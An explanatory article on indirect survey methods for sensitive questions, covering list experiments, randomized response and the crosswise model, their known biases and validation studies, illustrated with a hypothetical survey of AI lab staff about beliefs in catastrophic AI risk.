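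Lists may also get answers from people who would skip a direct question. In a 1994 American survey that Blair and Imai analyse, 6.5% of people gave no answer when interviewers asked directly about affirmative action, but everyone answered the list version.

### The two assumptions

The subtraction is valid only if each person's count on the long list equals the count they would have given on the short list, plus one if they hold the sensitive belief. Blair and Imai split this condition into two assumptions.

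The first assumption, called "no liars", is that people with the long list count the sensitive item if they hold the belief and leave it out if they don't. Ceiling and floor effects break this assumption, and so can worry about the group's result. An engineer may trust the list to hide their own answer and still not want a newspaper to report that 35% of AI lab staff think a catastrophe is that likely. The survey is meant to estimate that percentage, so the list gives this engineer no more reason to be honest than a direct question would.

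The second assumption, "no design effect", is that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how many control items a person counts. The assumption still holds if the AI statement makes someone drop the Mars statement and accept the one about medical research instead. People don't have to be honest about the control items, as long as they are equally dishonest on both lists.

### Longer lists can raise the count

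The long list has one more statement than the short one, and some people may give a higher number for that reason alone. Ostwald and Riambau (2019), in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, tested this in Singapore with a placebo item, a harmless statement that is false for everyone. Interviewers gave 757 people four ordinary statements. Another 492 people got the same four and a fifth saying the respondent had been invited to dinner with the prime minister at his official residence the following week.

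Nobody had been invited to dine with the prime minister, so the two averages should have matched. The short list averaged 1.72 and the longer one 1.85, so a list experiment would have estimated that 13% of people had an invitation. Among people with at most primary schooling, the averages were 1.49 and 2.08, though this group had only 146 people. Among those with a college education, both lists averaged 1.74.

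Earlier studies with placebo items had disagreed about whether longer lists raise the count. Ostwald and Riambau pooled them with their own, weighting each by its size, and found inflation of about 7 to 8 points. In the worked example, correcting for 8 points of inflation would lower the lab estimate from 35% to 27%, and the gap between the list and the direct question from 13 points to 5. Most lab staff have degrees, so the Singapore result suggests they would inflate their counts less. But Ostwald and Riambau warn that educated people may also inflate their counts when a questionnaire is long or they have little reason to answer carefully.

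Some statisticians also worry that the length of the list could affect answers, even among careful respondents. Someone may hesitate to accept all six statements on a list of six but accept the same six on a list of ten, because six then looks moderate.

Adding a placebo item to the short list addresses both problems, because both groups then see the same number of statements. Ostwald and Riambau say that the placebo should be obviously false and unrelated to the other items, but not so absurd that people stop taking the list seriously. They warn, for example, against a claim that the respondent can teleport. "Hospitals should stop using X-rays" might work on the list for lab staff, because nearly everyone would reject it and it is unrelated to Mars or passenger jets. Even with lists of equal length, some design effects are possible, because the AI statement could change how people respond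 to the control items in ways that the X-ray statement does not.

### People who lower their count

Some people who reject the sensitive item want to be sure that nobody associates them with it, and the only way they can show this on a list is by reporting a lower count. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, think this happened in a survey of 1,965 people in Spain. Respondents said how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards. The sensitive item was "immigrants". The control items followed the standard advice: drug dealers, whom most people dislike; compulsive gamblers, whom fewer people dislike; and labour unionists and multi-millionaires, who were supposed to divide opinion.

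The list estimate of antipathy towards immigrants was 12% across the whole sample, slightly less than the 16% who admitted it when asked directly. Among left-wing respondents, 5% admitted it directly, but the list estimate was minus 11% because people with the long list gave lower counts on average than those with the short one. Among centrist and right-wing respondents, the list estimate was about 8 points higher than the direct one.

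The negative estimate could be a fluke, because it was statistically significant only at a looser threshold than researchers normally use. But confusion and the longer list don't explain it well. Rinken and colleagues point out that either should have affected people of all political views. The extra item also added nearly the same time, just under five seconds, to the answers of both political groups. Following L.J. Zigerell's work on racism, the researchers suggest that some left-wing respondents subtracted more than one item from their count to make it unmistakable that they had nothing against immigrants.

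A lab employee who finds talk of extinction embarrassing might do the same with the AI item. In the worked example, if 20 of the 400 people with the long list each lowered their count by two, the average would fall by 0.10, lowering the estimate from 35% to 25%. Rinken and colleagues add that people who want to show support for a socially approved statement might overstate their count in the same way. On a safety team where worry is expected, that would make the belief look more common than it is. This is another reason to compare the lists within groups chosen beforehand.

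### Careless and confused answers

Agerberg and Tannenberg (2021), in *Dealing with measurement error in list experiments*, warn that inattentive people who answer at random can severely bias the results. Suppose these respondents pick each possible number with equal probability. Their answers would average 2 on a four-item list, where the options run from 0 to 4, and 2.5 on a five-item list, where they run from 0 to 5. This difference of 0.5 would make it look as if half of them held the sensitive belief.

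The estimate is then nine-tenths of the true prevalence plus one-tenth of 50%. If 35% of the group hold the belief, the estimate is 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 50 = 36.5%, which is close. If only 5% hold it, the estimate is 9.5%, nearly double the true figure.

Adding a placebo to the short list changes this error but doesn't remove it. Both lists now have five statements, so the random answers average 2.5 on each and add nothing to the difference. The estimate is nine-tenths of the true prevalence, which gives 4.5% for the rare belief and 31.5% for the common one. Under these assumptions, the placebo reduces the error when the belief is rare but increases it when more than a quarter of the group hold the belief. Whether to use one depends on how much researchers expect the longer list to inflate the estimate.

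Some respondents try to answer properly but don't understand the task. In *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying*, Kao and Lust (2022) took unusual care over privacy in Kenya, Malawi and Zambia by having interviewers turn their backs while respondents counted and entered the number on a tablet. Even so, interviewers reported that 55% of respondents gave away which statements applied to them and that 79% needed help counting. Only 22% of respondents said the question was too complicated. Less educated people were more likely to have each of these problems. Kao and Lust recommend that every list experiment include follow-up questions about whether the procedure worked.

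Lab staff would fill in an online form, so they couldn't blurt out an answer to an interviewer. Researchers could still check that staff had understood the instructions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, ran a list experiment on whether paid online survey takers had ever used AI to help complete a survey. Everyone assigned to the lists had to solve a practice example before seeing them, and those who got it wrong reread the instructions and tried again.

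### Pretesting the list

Researchers can find many of these problems by piloting a list on a small sample. Sehgal and colleagues used two pilots to choose their control items, checking for ambiguous statements, combinations for which too many people reported accepting none or all of the items, and items whose popularity changed between pilots. Each final list had an item that many people accepted, one that some accepted and one that few did.

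A pretest can also give early warning of deflated counts, if researchers heed it. Rinken and colleagues tested several lists on 220 people before their main survey and chose one that performed well. Some of the other lists had produced negative estimates, which in hindsight they see as a warning of the deflated counts in the main survey.

Testing a list on lab staff leaves fewer people for the main survey. Researchers could instead test it on machine learning engineers at other companies, who probably have similar opinions about space flight. But those engineers may not face the same pressure over the AI item, so the pretest would be better for finding confusing statements than for predicting who will report too low a count.

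### Testing the results for altered answers

After the survey, researchers can also check whether the two sets of counts fit the second assumption. Blair and Imai's test relies on the fact that an extra statement should either leave a person's count unchanged or raise it by one.

Two things follow. First, low counts should not be more common on the long list. In the example, 132 people counted at most one statement on the short list and 96 did on the long list, as expected. Second, the long list should not raise anyone's count by more than one. The 132 people who counted at most one on the short list would have counted at most two on the long one, so at least about 132 people given the long list should have counted two or fewer. In fact, 244 did. Researchers repeat both comparisons for every possible count. Small violations may be due to chance, so the test checks whether they are too large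 for that.

Blair and Imai applied the test to the first list experiment in political science, a 1991 American survey about racial prejudice. Respondents said how many items on a list made them angry or upset. The short list contained a higher petrol tax, athletes' million-dollar salaries and corporations that pollute. The long list added the sensitive item, a Black family moving in next door. About 1.3% of white respondents with the short list said that nothing on it upset them, compared with 3.0% of those with the long list. Adding an item should not increase this share. The increase was statistically significant, but only narrowly, so the list failed the test. A second long list in the same survey, whose sensitive item was Black leaders asking the government for affirmative action, passed.

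Passing the test is only weak evidence that the control answers stayed the same. Some people may raise their counts while others lower them, and these changes can offset each other. In Blair and Imai's simulations, the test had little power to detect altered answers when about half the group held the sensitive belief and people accepted about half the control items on average. Larger samples hardly helped. The worked example is fairly close to those conditions, with a prevalence of 35% and an average of 1.90 control items out of four. The Spanish list passed the test despite its estimate of minus 11% among left-wing respondents.

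## How well list experiments have worked on other sensitive subjects

Blair and colleagues had enough data to apply Blair and Imai's test to 166 list experiments, and 160 passed, although researchers whose lists fail may be less willing to publish the results. Better evidence of accuracy comes from the many surveys that used both a list and a direct question, and from a few cases where researchers knew the right answer.

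### Three decades of comparisons

Blair and colleagues looked for every list experiment run up to the end of 2017, published or not, and found 487 in 154 papers. For 264 of them, researchers had expected people to misreport, and an estimate from a direct question was available. Blair and colleagues subtracted the list estimate from the direct one and averaged the differences by subject, giving more weight to more precise experiments. If the list estimates are accurate, these averages measure sensitivity bias.

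*Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects ten misstated numbers in the article's text and a sentence that relied on one of them. The text gave the average for hostility to gay people as 2 points of over-reporting, for example, when the estimate is 1.0 point of under-reporting. The article's summary table was correct. The figures below are the correct ones, and a plus sign means over-reporting.

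| Subject | Experiments | Average bias (points) | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | +14.2 | +7 to +21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8.4 | −13 to −4 |
| Having voted | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +3.8 | −2 to +9 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Hostility to gay people | 16 | −1.0 | −8 to +6 |
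| Favourable views of gay people | 5 | −1.8 | −19 to +14 |

The biases are largest where somebody with power could punish people for the wrong answer. A dictatorship can imprison its critics, and selling a vote is illegal in most places. For questions about prejudice, where the usual risk is an interviewer's disapproval, the average biases are close to zero. This surprised Blair and colleagues, who suggest that either people really hold the views they state or the lists don't give them enough cover to admit to worse ones.

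The averages hide a lot of variation. For a new survey on vote buying, the model gives a 95% probability that the bias lies between −24.9 and +8.1 points. In one American survey from 1994, people under-reported racial prejudice by about 10 points on policy questions but over-reported it by about 10 points on questions such as interracial dating. Averaging the two kinds of question would have given a bias near zero, as if everyone had answered candidly.

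Most of the experiments behind the table were small. Only 59 of the 264 had enough respondents to detect a typical bias reliably, so an average near zero is weak evidence that there is no bias. Blair and colleagues say only that they can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most subjects. Every figure in the table is also a gap between two methods, so it will be wrong if lists miss concealed views or add false positives.

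### A vote with a known result

In November 2011, Mississippi voted on an amendment to the state constitution declaring that life begins at conception. In a telephone poll the day before, 44% of likely voters said they would vote no and 11% were undecided. In the election 57.6% voted no, more than the 55% there would have been if every undecided voter had voted no. Many voters had probably misled the pollsters about the amendment, because the poll was close to the result on the other ballot questions.

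Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used the amendment vote to test four ways of asking sensitive questions. They telephoned 2,655 people listed in state records as having voted, in 19 counties where 65.3% of votes had been against the amendment. Most respondents answered one or two indirect questions and then the direct one. When asked directly, only 30% said they had voted no, while 45% said yes and 19% wouldn't answer or didn't know.

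The four control items were discussing politics with family or friends, voting for Governor Phil Bryant, paying union dues and giving money to the conservative Tea Party movement. The long list added voting yes on the amendment. People counted an average of 1.54 items on the short list and 2.11 on the long one, which suggests that 56% had voted yes and 44% no. The 44% is still 21 points below the official share of no votes, though a statistical model applied to the same counts reduced the shortfall to about 15 points.

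The other two methods were randomized response, in which people tossed a coin in private before answering, and an endorsement experiment. In the endorsement experiment, everyone rated Governor Bryant, but a random half first heard that he had campaigned for the amendment. The researchers took lower ratings from that half as a sign of opposition to the amendment.

| Method | Average error in the share voting no (points) | Gave no answer |
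|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −23.6 | 19% |
| List experiment | −14.9 | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | +6.9 | under 1% |
| Randomized response | +4.0 | 13% |

The list removed a little over a third of the bias, so a researcher relying on it would have estimated the sensitivity bias at about 9 points instead of about 24. If lists elsewhere miss as much of the bias, the averages in the larger comparison are too low.

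The bias of 24 points is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. The list failed Blair and Imai's test, since the counts implied that one category contained a negative number of people. Rosenfeld and colleagues couldn't explain why, but think the fault may account for part of the list's poor performance. They also chose counties where opposition was much stronger than support for the Republican candidate for governor would predict, expecting people there to have the most to hide.

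Only 5.3% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part. If opponents of the amendment were less willing to talk to a pollster, some of the shortfall came from their absence from the sample rather than from false answers. This probably isn't the main explanation, because randomized response drew on the same pool of willing people and came within 4 points of the vote result.

### Checking each respondent against the records

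Ballots are secret, so the Mississippi study could compare group totals but not individual answers. Whether someone voted, however, is on record. Kuhn and Vivyan used this in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* to study nonvoters in two 2017 elections. They analysed a postal survey of 3,455 New Zealanders and an online survey of 3,189 Londoners. Marked electoral rolls showed whether 3,451 of the New Zealanders and 2,595 of the Londoners had voted.

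Since lists hide individual answers, the researchers divided each sample into voters and non-voters and analysed each group separately. Among voters, the true share of non-voters is zero, so any estimate above that reflects false positives. Among non-voters, the estimate should be 100%, and any shortfall reflects people the list missed.

| | New Zealand, direct | New Zealand, list | London, direct | London, list |
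|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters counted as non-voters | 0.2% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| Non-voters counted as voters | 29% | 39% | 27% | 43% |

More than a quarter of the non-voters lied when asked directly, and there is no sign that the lists made them more honest. The lists did worse than the direct question among non-voters, but the samples included so few non-voters that the difference may be due to chance. The lists were more clearly worse among voters, wrongly classing 7 or 8% of them as non-voters, an error that almost never occurred with the direct question. Overall, the share of respondents classified correctly was 7 percentage points lower with the lists in New Zealand and 8 points lower in London.

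The usual checks had not revealed the problem. Both lists passed Blair and Imai's test, produced higher estimates of non-voting than the direct question, and came closer to the official rate for the whole population. In New Zealand, the direct estimate was 15.8 points too low and the list estimate 10.2. Under the more-is-better assumption, the list would have been judged more accurate, but most of the additional non-voting it estimated came from people who had voted.

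Even knowing the true rate in the sample would not have exposed the problem in London. About 13% of the Londoners with a known voting record hadn't voted. Based on the error rates above, the direct question would give an estimate of about 11% and the list about 14%. The list looks slightly better because the voters it wrongly counted as non-voters offset the non-voters it missed.

Carelessness seems to explain much of this. In London, 12% of respondents answered the list question quickly and couldn't recall its first or last item soon afterwards. The list was much less accurate for them than for everyone else. Among the more careful respondents, it did about as well as the direct question.

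Kuhn and Vivyan don't conclude that direct questions are always better. A list is more useful when many people hold the sensitive belief and many of them deny it. By the less cautious of their two estimates, 14% of respondents didn't engage properly with the list question. If half of those respondents end up in the wrong category and everyone else answers honestly, the list misclassifies 7% of people, however common the belief is.

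A direct question misclassifies only the people who lie. In the lab from the first section, 40% of staff hold the belief and three in eight of those deny it when asked directly, so 15% of the direct answers are false and the list would do better. If only 10% held the belief and half of them denied it, 5% of the direct answers would be false, and the direct question would do better.

### Approval of Vladimir Putin

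Of the subjects studied with list experiments, support for a president who punishes dissent is probably the most similar to a lab employee's views on the company's work. In both cases, a powerful institution prefers a particular answer, and people may doubt that a survey is private.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, included list experiments in two national surveys of about 1,600 people each, run by the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation. When asked directly, 86% of respondents said they supported Putin's activities in January 2015, and 88% did in March. One short list named three other party leaders, and the long list added Putin. In January, respondents supported an average of 1.11 politicians on the short list and 1.92 on the long one, and the difference gives an estimate of 81% support for Putin. The same method with past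 leaders (Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin) on the short list gave 79%. Across both months, the list estimates were 5 to 9 points lower than the direct answers.

The lists may have suffered from a floor effect, in which people who supported none of the listed politicians claimed to support one. If everyone who reported supporting exactly one had done this, support for Putin in January would have been as low as 44 to 47%. Frye and colleagues thought that implausible, since many Russians do support Putin and none of the others.

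They also suspected that adding a name to the list made people count fewer of the others. To check, they ran a list experiment on support for Fidel Castro, about whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie. The direct question put his support at 60% and the list put it at 51%, a gap as large as the gap for Putin. They concluded that most of Putin's support was genuine.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the work in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), after the Russian state had become more repressive. They ran further lists between November 2020 and June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The gaps for Putin grew, but so did the gaps for people whom it was safe to like or dislike. The table shows some of the results, with a range where they used more than one list.

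| Figure and date | Direct question | List | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 19 to 23 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21 to 23 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Pavel Grudinin (a Communist candidate), June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% | 21 to 29 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% | 14 to 31 |

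The experiments suggested about as much faked approval for Castro, who was dead, and Brezhnev, who had led the Soviet Union until 1982, as for Putin. Taken alone, the figures for Putin would suggest that 20% or more of Russians were faking approval, but fear doesn't easily explain the results for the other two. Frye and colleagues think it more likely that the longer list lowers people's counts regardless of who is on it, and that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls indicated. They don't rule out some exaggeration. They also can't say why the effect grew after 2015, though interviewers had switched from paper to tablets in the meantime.

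The gap between direct and list-based estimates of support for Castro can serve as a rough correction to the same gap for Putin. In June 2022, on lists of politicians, the gap was 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro, which leaves 7 points that fear might explain. On lists of everyday statements, such as being satisfied with one's income, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, which leaves nothing. The margin of error on each difference is at least 12 points either way, so the data fit both a population that was entirely candid about Putin and one in which nearly a fifth were pretending to support him.

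The results for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny complicate the researchers' preferred explanation. In early 2021, soon after Navalny's arrest, 20 to 22% of people said they supported him, and the list estimates were 15 to 23%. If long lists lower the count for everyone, his real support was probably higher than the lists showed, and some people were hiding it. It would be odd if people were afraid to admit supporting Navalny but felt no pressure to claim they supported Putin.

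Researchers surveying lab staff should measure the method's own error in the same survey. They can't reuse a correction from another survey, because the longer list raised people's counts in Singapore and lowered them in Russia. They could run a second list experiment on a harmless forecast, such as whether people will walk on Mars by 2040, and also ask about it directly. Suppose 30% accept the Mars forecast when asked directly, but the list estimates 20%. Then a list estimate 10 points below the direct one for the AI statement is no evidence that anyone is exaggerating their worry. If the two estimates for the AI statement are equal, about 10% of staff may be hiding a belief that the risk is serious.

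### The likely size of the bias among professionals

Much of this evidence comes from members of the public talking to an interviewer, by phone in Mississippi and in person in Russia. Professionals who fill in an online form have no interviewer to impress, which removes one common reason to misreport. Blair and colleagues couldn't test whether biases are smaller online, because how a survey was run depended too closely on its subject. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) doesn't fill this gap, because it ran list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 rather than on people.

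The pooled results still give a starting point. In the 196 experiments where researchers expected under-reporting, the average bias was −3.5 points, and the model estimates that half of the true biases lie between −11 and +4. In the 68 where they expected over-reporting, the average was +12, with half between +3 and +20. But nearly a third of those 68 were about support for authoritarian regimes, which can imprison their critics. AI companies can dismiss or sue their staff but can't imprison them, so the bias among their staff may be smaller.

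A bias of up to about 10 points in either direction therefore seems plausible for most groups of professionals in a confidential online survey, with many groups close to zero. It could reach 15 points where staff think their employer can trace their answers, as in the survey with a company login, or where nearly all their colleagues share one view. Biases above 20 points do occur, as in Mississippi, but the researchers there had looked for the places where such biases were most likely.

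Suppose 30% of a lab's staff accept the 10% statement in a confidential survey. Given these past results, a true figure between 20% and 40% would be unsurprising. A true figure of 60% would require 30 points of under-reporting, which is outside even the model's 95% range (−26 to +19) for beliefs that researchers expected people to hide. That range could be too narrow if list experiments usually miss as much as the one in Mississippi did.

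## Randomized response and the crosswise model

Randomized response, whose estimate came closest to the official vote in the Mississippi study, has several versions. They differ in the source of randomness and in what respondents have to say.

### Warner's design

Stanley Warner published the first version of randomized response in 1965. In his design, a random device picks either the sensitive statement or its opposite, and the respondent says "true" or "false" without revealing which statement came up.

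Lab staff could each toss two coins in private. Anyone who gets two heads responds to the 10% statement from the example list, and everyone else responds to the opposite statement, that the chance is below 10%.

Suppose 800 people take part and 240 of them (30%) hold the belief. About 200 people get two heads, and 60 of them say "true". The other 600 get the opposite statement, and the 420 of them who don't hold the belief say "true". That makes about 480 "true" answers, or 60%.

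The researchers see only the 60%, but they know that the probability of getting the sensitive statement, *p*, is 25%. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, give the formula:

*prevalence = (share saying "true" + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)*

Here the estimated prevalence is (0.60 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.50 − 1) = 0.30. The formula works because 75% of people would say "true" if nobody held the belief, and 25% would if everybody did. Each percentage point of prevalence lowers that share by half a point, so a share of 60%, which is 15 points below 75%, implies a prevalence of 30%.

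An engineer who says "true" may have got two heads and think the risk is at least 10%, or got a tail and think it is lower. With a single coin, *p* would be 50% and about half the staff would say "true" whatever they believed, so the answers would reveal nothing about the group either. Values of *p* close to 50% hide individual beliefs well but make the estimate less precise.

### Forced answers and unrelated questions

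In the forced-response design, the device sometimes tells people what to say. For example, people who roll a one say "yes", people who roll a six say "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. Among 600 staff, about 100 would have to say "yes" and 100 "no". If 30% hold the belief, 120 of the remaining 400 would say "yes", making 220 in all, or 36.7%. The formula removes the forced answers:

*prevalence = (share saying "yes" − share told to say "yes") ÷ share told to answer truthfully*

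This gives (0.367 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667 = 0.30. A "yes" doesn't prove that someone holds the belief, because the die may have required that answer. But "no" still feels safer, and some people say it whatever they roll. *Pouring water into wine* (Walzenbach and Hinz, 2019) reviews several studies with this problem. In one experiment, the researchers controlled the random device and could see that between 4% and 26% of people disobeyed instructions to give an embarrassing answer. If a fifth of the 100 staff who rolled a one refused to say "yes", the estimate would fall from 30% to 25%. On a safety team where it is embarrassing to be calm about AI risk, people might refuse to say "no" instead, and the estimate would be too high.

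In the unrelated-question design, a randomizing device sends some respondents to the sensitive question and the rest to a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in the first half of the year. No one has to say something false, but a "yes" can still look like an admission. Researchers take the overall share of "yes" answers, subtract the share they expect to come from the harmless question, and divide by the share of people sent to the sensitive one.

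### The crosswise model

Yu, Tian and Tang proposed the crosswise model in 2008. It needs no coins or dice, and neither of its two answers looks like an admission. Lab staff would read two statements:

- *There is at least a 10% chance that, before 2100, advanced AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people.*
- *My mother was born in January, February or March.*

They would then say whether their answers to the two statements are the same (both true or both false) or different. About a quarter of people have a mother born in those months, so *p* is 0.25 again.

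If 30% of staff hold the belief, 7.5% will accept both statements (0.30 × 0.25) and 52.5% will reject both (0.70 × 0.75). Together, 60% will answer "same". The mother's birthday does the job of Warner's coins, so the formula is identical and recovers 30%:

*prevalence = (share answering "same" + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)*

The calculation assumes that people's beliefs about AI are unrelated to when their mothers were born, that *p* is correct, and that everyone follows the instructions.

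### How much one answer reveals

Of the 800 staff, 320 would answer "different", made up of 180 who hold the belief and 140 who don't. If a manager thinks 30% of staff hold the belief and learns that an engineer answered "different", the manager should raise the estimated chance that the engineer holds it from 30% to 56%. An answer of "same" should instead lower it to 12.5%. In the forced-response example, a "yes" would raise the chance to 68% and a "no" would lower it to 8%.

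Atsusaka and Stevenson (2020), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, describe the crosswise model as fully protecting respondents. It does in the sense that no answer proves what a respondent believes, whereas someone who counts all five statements in a list experiment reveals that they hold the sensitive belief. But a crosswise answer is still some evidence about the person's belief, and a manager who found out the mother's birthday could work out the belief with certainty. Researchers should therefore choose a birthday that the employer is unlikely to know or be able to look up.

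### Random answers

Some people misread the instructions or click on anything to get to the next page. Suppose none of the 800 staff hold the belief, but 80 of them (10%) pick an answer at random. About 40 of these will answer "same", as will 540 of the 720 who follow the instructions. The total is 580, or 72.5%, which the formula converts to an estimated prevalence of 5%.

Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, because they split evenly between "same" and "different". The estimate equals the prevalence among careful respondents multiplied by their share of the sample, plus half the share who answer at random. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite studies estimating that 12% to 30% of answers to crosswise questions are random.

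| True prevalence | Estimate if 10% answer at random | Estimate if 30% answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 15% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 32% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 77% | 71% |

The error from random answers is largest for beliefs that almost nobody or almost everybody holds. It is smaller for a belief that about a third of staff hold, but it could still be as large as the bias researchers are looking for. If 22% of a lab's staff hold the belief and say so when asked directly, random answers from 30% of respondents would produce a crosswise estimate of about 30%. Researchers would wrongly conclude that about 8% of the staff were hiding the belief.

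### The early evidence

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues pooled studies published between 1965 and 2000, before the crosswise model existed. They reached a favourable conclusion about randomized response, based on two kinds of evidence.

In six studies, researchers knew that every respondent had the sensitive trait, so any denial was false. On average, randomized response gave the wrong answer for 38% of people, compared with 49% for other methods. This comparison doesn't depend on the more-is-better assumption, but it can't measure false positives, because everyone in the samples had the trait. The 38% is also less impressive than it looks, since respondents who answered entirely at random would have produced an error of 50%, about the same as the conventional methods. Randomized response did better in three of the five studies that compared it with another method, and worse in two.

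The remaining 32 studies had no records to check against, so they rely on the more-is-better assumption (reversed for subjects people boast about). By that standard, randomized response did better on 168 of 226 questions. Its advantage was larger over face-to-face interviews than over self-completed questionnaires. It may therefore be smaller in a survey of lab staff, who would be filling in a form.

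### Cheating at dice

In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann created a sensitive behaviour they could measure. In late 2013 they recruited 6,505 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 6,152. Participants received $1 for the survey and another $2 if they won a dice game.

Half of the participants played a prediction game. They thought of a number, rolled a die on the screen and said whether they had guessed right. Nobody could check the guesses, but only one in six should have been right, so the researchers could calculate that about 25% of these players had cheated. The other participants won if they rolled a six. The software recorded their rolls, so the researchers could identify about 5% of them as cheats.

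Later in the survey, the researchers asked the players whether they had reported their result honestly. A random part of the sample got a direct question, and the others got a crosswise, forced-response or unrelated-question version.

In the prediction game, the direct question identified 10% of the cheats. The forced-response and unrelated-question designs did little or no better. The crosswise model identified 28%, but it also counted 10.7% of the honest players as cheats.

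Among 100 players, 25 of them cheats, the crosswise model would therefore count about 7 of the cheats and 8 honest people as cheats. Its estimate of 15% is closer to the truth than the direct question's estimate of under 5%, so it would have looked better both against the known total and under the more-is-better assumption. But more than half of the people it counted were honest. It classified about 74 players in 100 correctly, against about 77 for the direct question, though the difference could be due to chance.

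Some of the increase in the detection rate, from 10% to 28% of cheats, seems to have come from more honest answers. If the false positives came from random answers, about 21% of players answered randomly. Random answers from the same share of cheats would have raised the detection rate to about 19%, so greater honesty would explain roughly half of the increase.

In the game with recorded rolls, the direct question was clearly more accurate than the indirect methods. The crosswise model falsely counted 12% of honest players as cheats and overestimated cheating by about 8 points. The direct question identified about 70% of the cheats, probably because players realised that the researchers could check. Höglinger and Jann suspect that some players felt safe lying under the indirect methods. The forced-response estimate in this game was slightly below zero, a sign that people had refused to give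 the prescribed answer.

The participants were paid online workers answering questions about a $2 bonus, and Höglinger and Jann caution against generalising to other groups. Höglinger and Diekmann found the same fault in a German panel, where the crosswise estimates were 8% for having received a donated organ and 5% for having had Chagas disease, a tropical infection that hardly anyone in Germany has had. In the same survey, the crosswise estimate of heavy drinking was 12 points above the direct one, a gap that most earlier researchers would have attributed to more honest answers.

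### Pooled comparisons with direct questions

*A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas, 2021) covered 141 items from 33 publications and found an average difference of 4.88 points between crosswise and direct questions. For a rare behaviour, random answers from a tenth of respondents would produce a gap of about that size. The gap measures concealment only if the more-is-better assumption holds.

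Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, were more positive. Of the 45 studies they reviewed, 39 applied the more-is-better assumption, and 17 of those concluded that more is not always better. In their pooled analysis of 89 items, the crosswise model outperformed direct questions on all but five, and its advantage was larger for more sensitive subjects.

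But Sagoe and colleagues treated an item as more sensitive the further its direct estimate was from 50%, without asking anyone how sensitive the topic was. Random answers would produce the same pattern, because they distort an estimate most when the true figure is far from 50%. They would also explain why the two methods agreed on items with a direct estimate of about 50%. So the analysis can't show whether the indirect method makes people candid or confuses them.

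Walzenbach and Hinz found a way to separate the two explanations without records. They asked 1,340 people in the German town of Konstanz whether they had given blood in the past year, which few people do and many would like to claim. If the crosswise model made people more honest, its estimate should be lower than the direct one, while random answers would make it higher. The direct question gave 11.1% and the crosswise model 18.1%. If the direct figure was right, about 18% of people answered the crosswise question at random, and more did if some people had falsely claimed to be donors when asked directly. *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions* (Walzenbach and Hinz, 2023) reports five further experiments with a similar design, and the crosswise model did not verifiably reduce bias in any of them.

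### Traits that nobody has

Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, compared direct, crosswise and list questions about whether people had had dengue fever or Chagas disease or received a donated organ. They surveyed 2,607 students at the University of Mainz and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel. Nearly everyone should have said no, so the results don't depend on assuming that higher estimates are more accurate.

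The crosswise model produced false positives for every item in both samples, at rates from 5.2% to 14.7% and averaging 10.7%. Lists did better, with only one of six estimates significantly above zero (9.6% for a donated organ in the Swiss panel) and a pooled estimate not significantly different from zero. These list results are more reassuring than those from the studies in Singapore, New Zealand and London, where lists produced false positives. But the experiment can't show whether lists make people more willing to admit a trait they have.

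Careless answers explain some of the false positives. In the Swiss panel, 58% of people spent under 30 seconds on the page that explained the crosswise model, and they produced more false positives than those who took longer.

The harmless questions also caused errors. Wolter and Diekmann put them directly to another random group and found that some answers were more or less common than theory predicted. Among the students, 26.6% said that their mother's birthday fell in the first six days of a month, compared with a predicted 19.7%. With that question, a survey in which nobody held the sensitive belief and everyone followed the instructions would still give an estimate of about 11%. When Wolter and Diekmann used the measured figures instead of the theoretical ones, the students' false positives were no longer statistically significant, while those in the Swiss panel shrank but remained.

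For a lab survey, asking about the month of birth looks safer than asking about the day, because the students' answers about months were close to what theory predicts. The harmless statement should also be false for most people. Statements that were true for most people, such as having a birthday between March and December, raised the false positive rate by 12 points.

### Removing careless respondents

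Ordinary attention checks don't fix the crosswise model. In the dice study, Höglinger and Jann excluded the 3% of participants who failed one, but the model still misclassified at least a tenth of the honest players as cheats. Asking people whether they clicked at random doesn't help much either. Fewer than 5% of Wolter and Diekmann's Swiss respondents admitted it for any item, and removing them barely changed the estimates.

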